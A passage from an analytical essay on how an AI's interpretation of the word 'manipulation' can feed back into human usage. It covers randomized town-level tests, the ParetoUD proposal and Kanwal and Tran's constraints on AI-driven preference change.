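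In the last row, the AI has no influence. People became stricter, perhaps because of a court case, and the AI followed them. Collecting more models wouldn't show whether the AI had influenced people, because some pattern of outside change could always explain the series. Developers would need to know how usage changed among similar people whom the AI hadn't influenced.

Sharpening makes the estimate of β misleading in another way. Near 0.84, the test loop shrinks small disturbances to about a tenth of their size in each round, so developers in a strict country would estimate β at about 0.1. Near 0.27, it shrinks them to about four tenths, so developers in a lenient country would estimate β at about 0.4. Both teams would conclude that the loop had only one fixed point and that their country was at it.

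### Giving separate populations different interpretations

As described earlier, researchers could test for a second fixed point by giving randomly chosen groups AIs with different interpretations. If the groups were towns that started at 0.45 and 0.55, the gap after one round would be 0.06 with a faithful AI and nearly 0.18 with a sharpening one. If 1,000 people in each town each judged one appeal, the margin of error for the gap would be about 0.04, small enough to tell these results apart. But people in a town influence each other, and a local scandal could affect all of them, so researchers would need many towns. They would also have to stop neighbouring towns from influencing each other, which is hard when everyone uses the same internet.

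Experiments on this scale are possible. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw and found that the emotions they expressed changed. It drew heavy criticism because Facebook hadn't asked users for specific consent. Researchers testing the meaning of "manipulation" could ask for consent, but participants who knew the purpose might monitor how they used the word. Their friends and children might also pick up the new usage without having consented.

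The test could also cause the harm it is meant to detect. If there are two fixed points, some towns may stay at the one researchers assigned them, and moving a town back may take a larger push than moving it there did. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping the starting difference small and stopping as soon as the gap widened. They could also begin with an invented word for some minor discourtesy, though people might hold more stubbornly to their meaning of a word like "manipulation".

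But releasing one AI to everyone is also an experiment, without consent or a comparison group. If a company is going to release an AI anyway and considers two interpretations equally defensible, trying an AI with each interpretation in a few towns first seems easier to justify than giving everybody the same one. This argument doesn't cover an interpretation that the company already believes is worse.

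### Acting only where the interpretations agree

An AI could leave the meaning of "manipulation" open and do only what isn't manipulative under any of the rival interpretations. It could read out a train timetable, for example, but not invent a deadline. Carroll and colleagues propose a formal version called ParetoUD. A policy qualifies if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI chooses one that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

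They admit that doing nothing may be the only policy that qualifies, as in Bob's case. The choice of rival interpretations also matters, because adding one can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. If a single eccentric interpretation could block an action, anyone who disliked the AI could block its actions by inventing one.

Withholding every disputed appeal can also push usage of "manipulation" towards the strict meaning, even if the rule was supposed to leave the question open. An AI that follows this rule behaves exactly like one that considers all disputed appeals manipulation. If people learn from its behaviour in the test loop, usage settles at 0.84.

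Sometimes the AI can find an action that both sides accept. It could ask the man whether he wants only the survival figures or would also like to talk about what the screening means for his family. People who think manipulation must be hidden would have little to object to, because the AI is asking openly, and so would people who think manipulation is pressure, because the man can easily decline. The AI could also tell him that people disagree about emotional appeals. But constant requests for permission would be tiresome, and in an emergency there may be no time for them.

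### Governing the change instead of preventing it

Kanwal and Tran reject the aim behind several of these measures. They argue that preferences form through interaction with other people, tools and institutions, so every AI that people use regularly will shape what they want. They think designers should decide which changes are acceptable and limit the rest. The forum post *AI models inherently alter “human values”* supports their argument with the example of Gail, who likes archery and ukulele covers. After three months of recommended videos, Gail is competing in archery tournaments and is tired of the ukulele. A system that kept matching its recommendations to Gail's original interests would still have changed those interests, and would now be recommending the wrong videos.

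Kanwal and Tran sketch five constraints. An AI shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, lead them to outcomes they later regret, change them too much or too fast, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The proposal is conceptual, and Kanwal and Tran haven't tested it.

Two of these constraints help little with self-confirming meanings. Kanwal and Tran judge regret by the preferences people have at the end, and people at 0.27 and at 0.84 may be equally content with their usage. The constraint on beliefs covers factual errors but explicitly excludes moral disagreements, and the dispute about the man and his daughter may not be factual.

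The limit on influence would do more. It caps how far people's preferences can be from where they would be under a baseline policy, both in each round and summed over all rounds. If it were applied to usage, with a baseline of 0.60 and a cap of 1.5 on the sum over ten rounds, a population at 0.27 would exceed the cap in the fifth round and one at 0.84 in the seventh. The AI with the fixed 2021 meaning, which holds usage at about 0.70, would stay within it.

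This limit depends on the same hard-to-define counterfactual. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting, so for teaching it might be what a human tutor would do. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with discrimination or addiction. If people had long ignored how relatives pressure the elderly over their wills, a tight limit would stop an AI from helping people see that pressure as manipulation.
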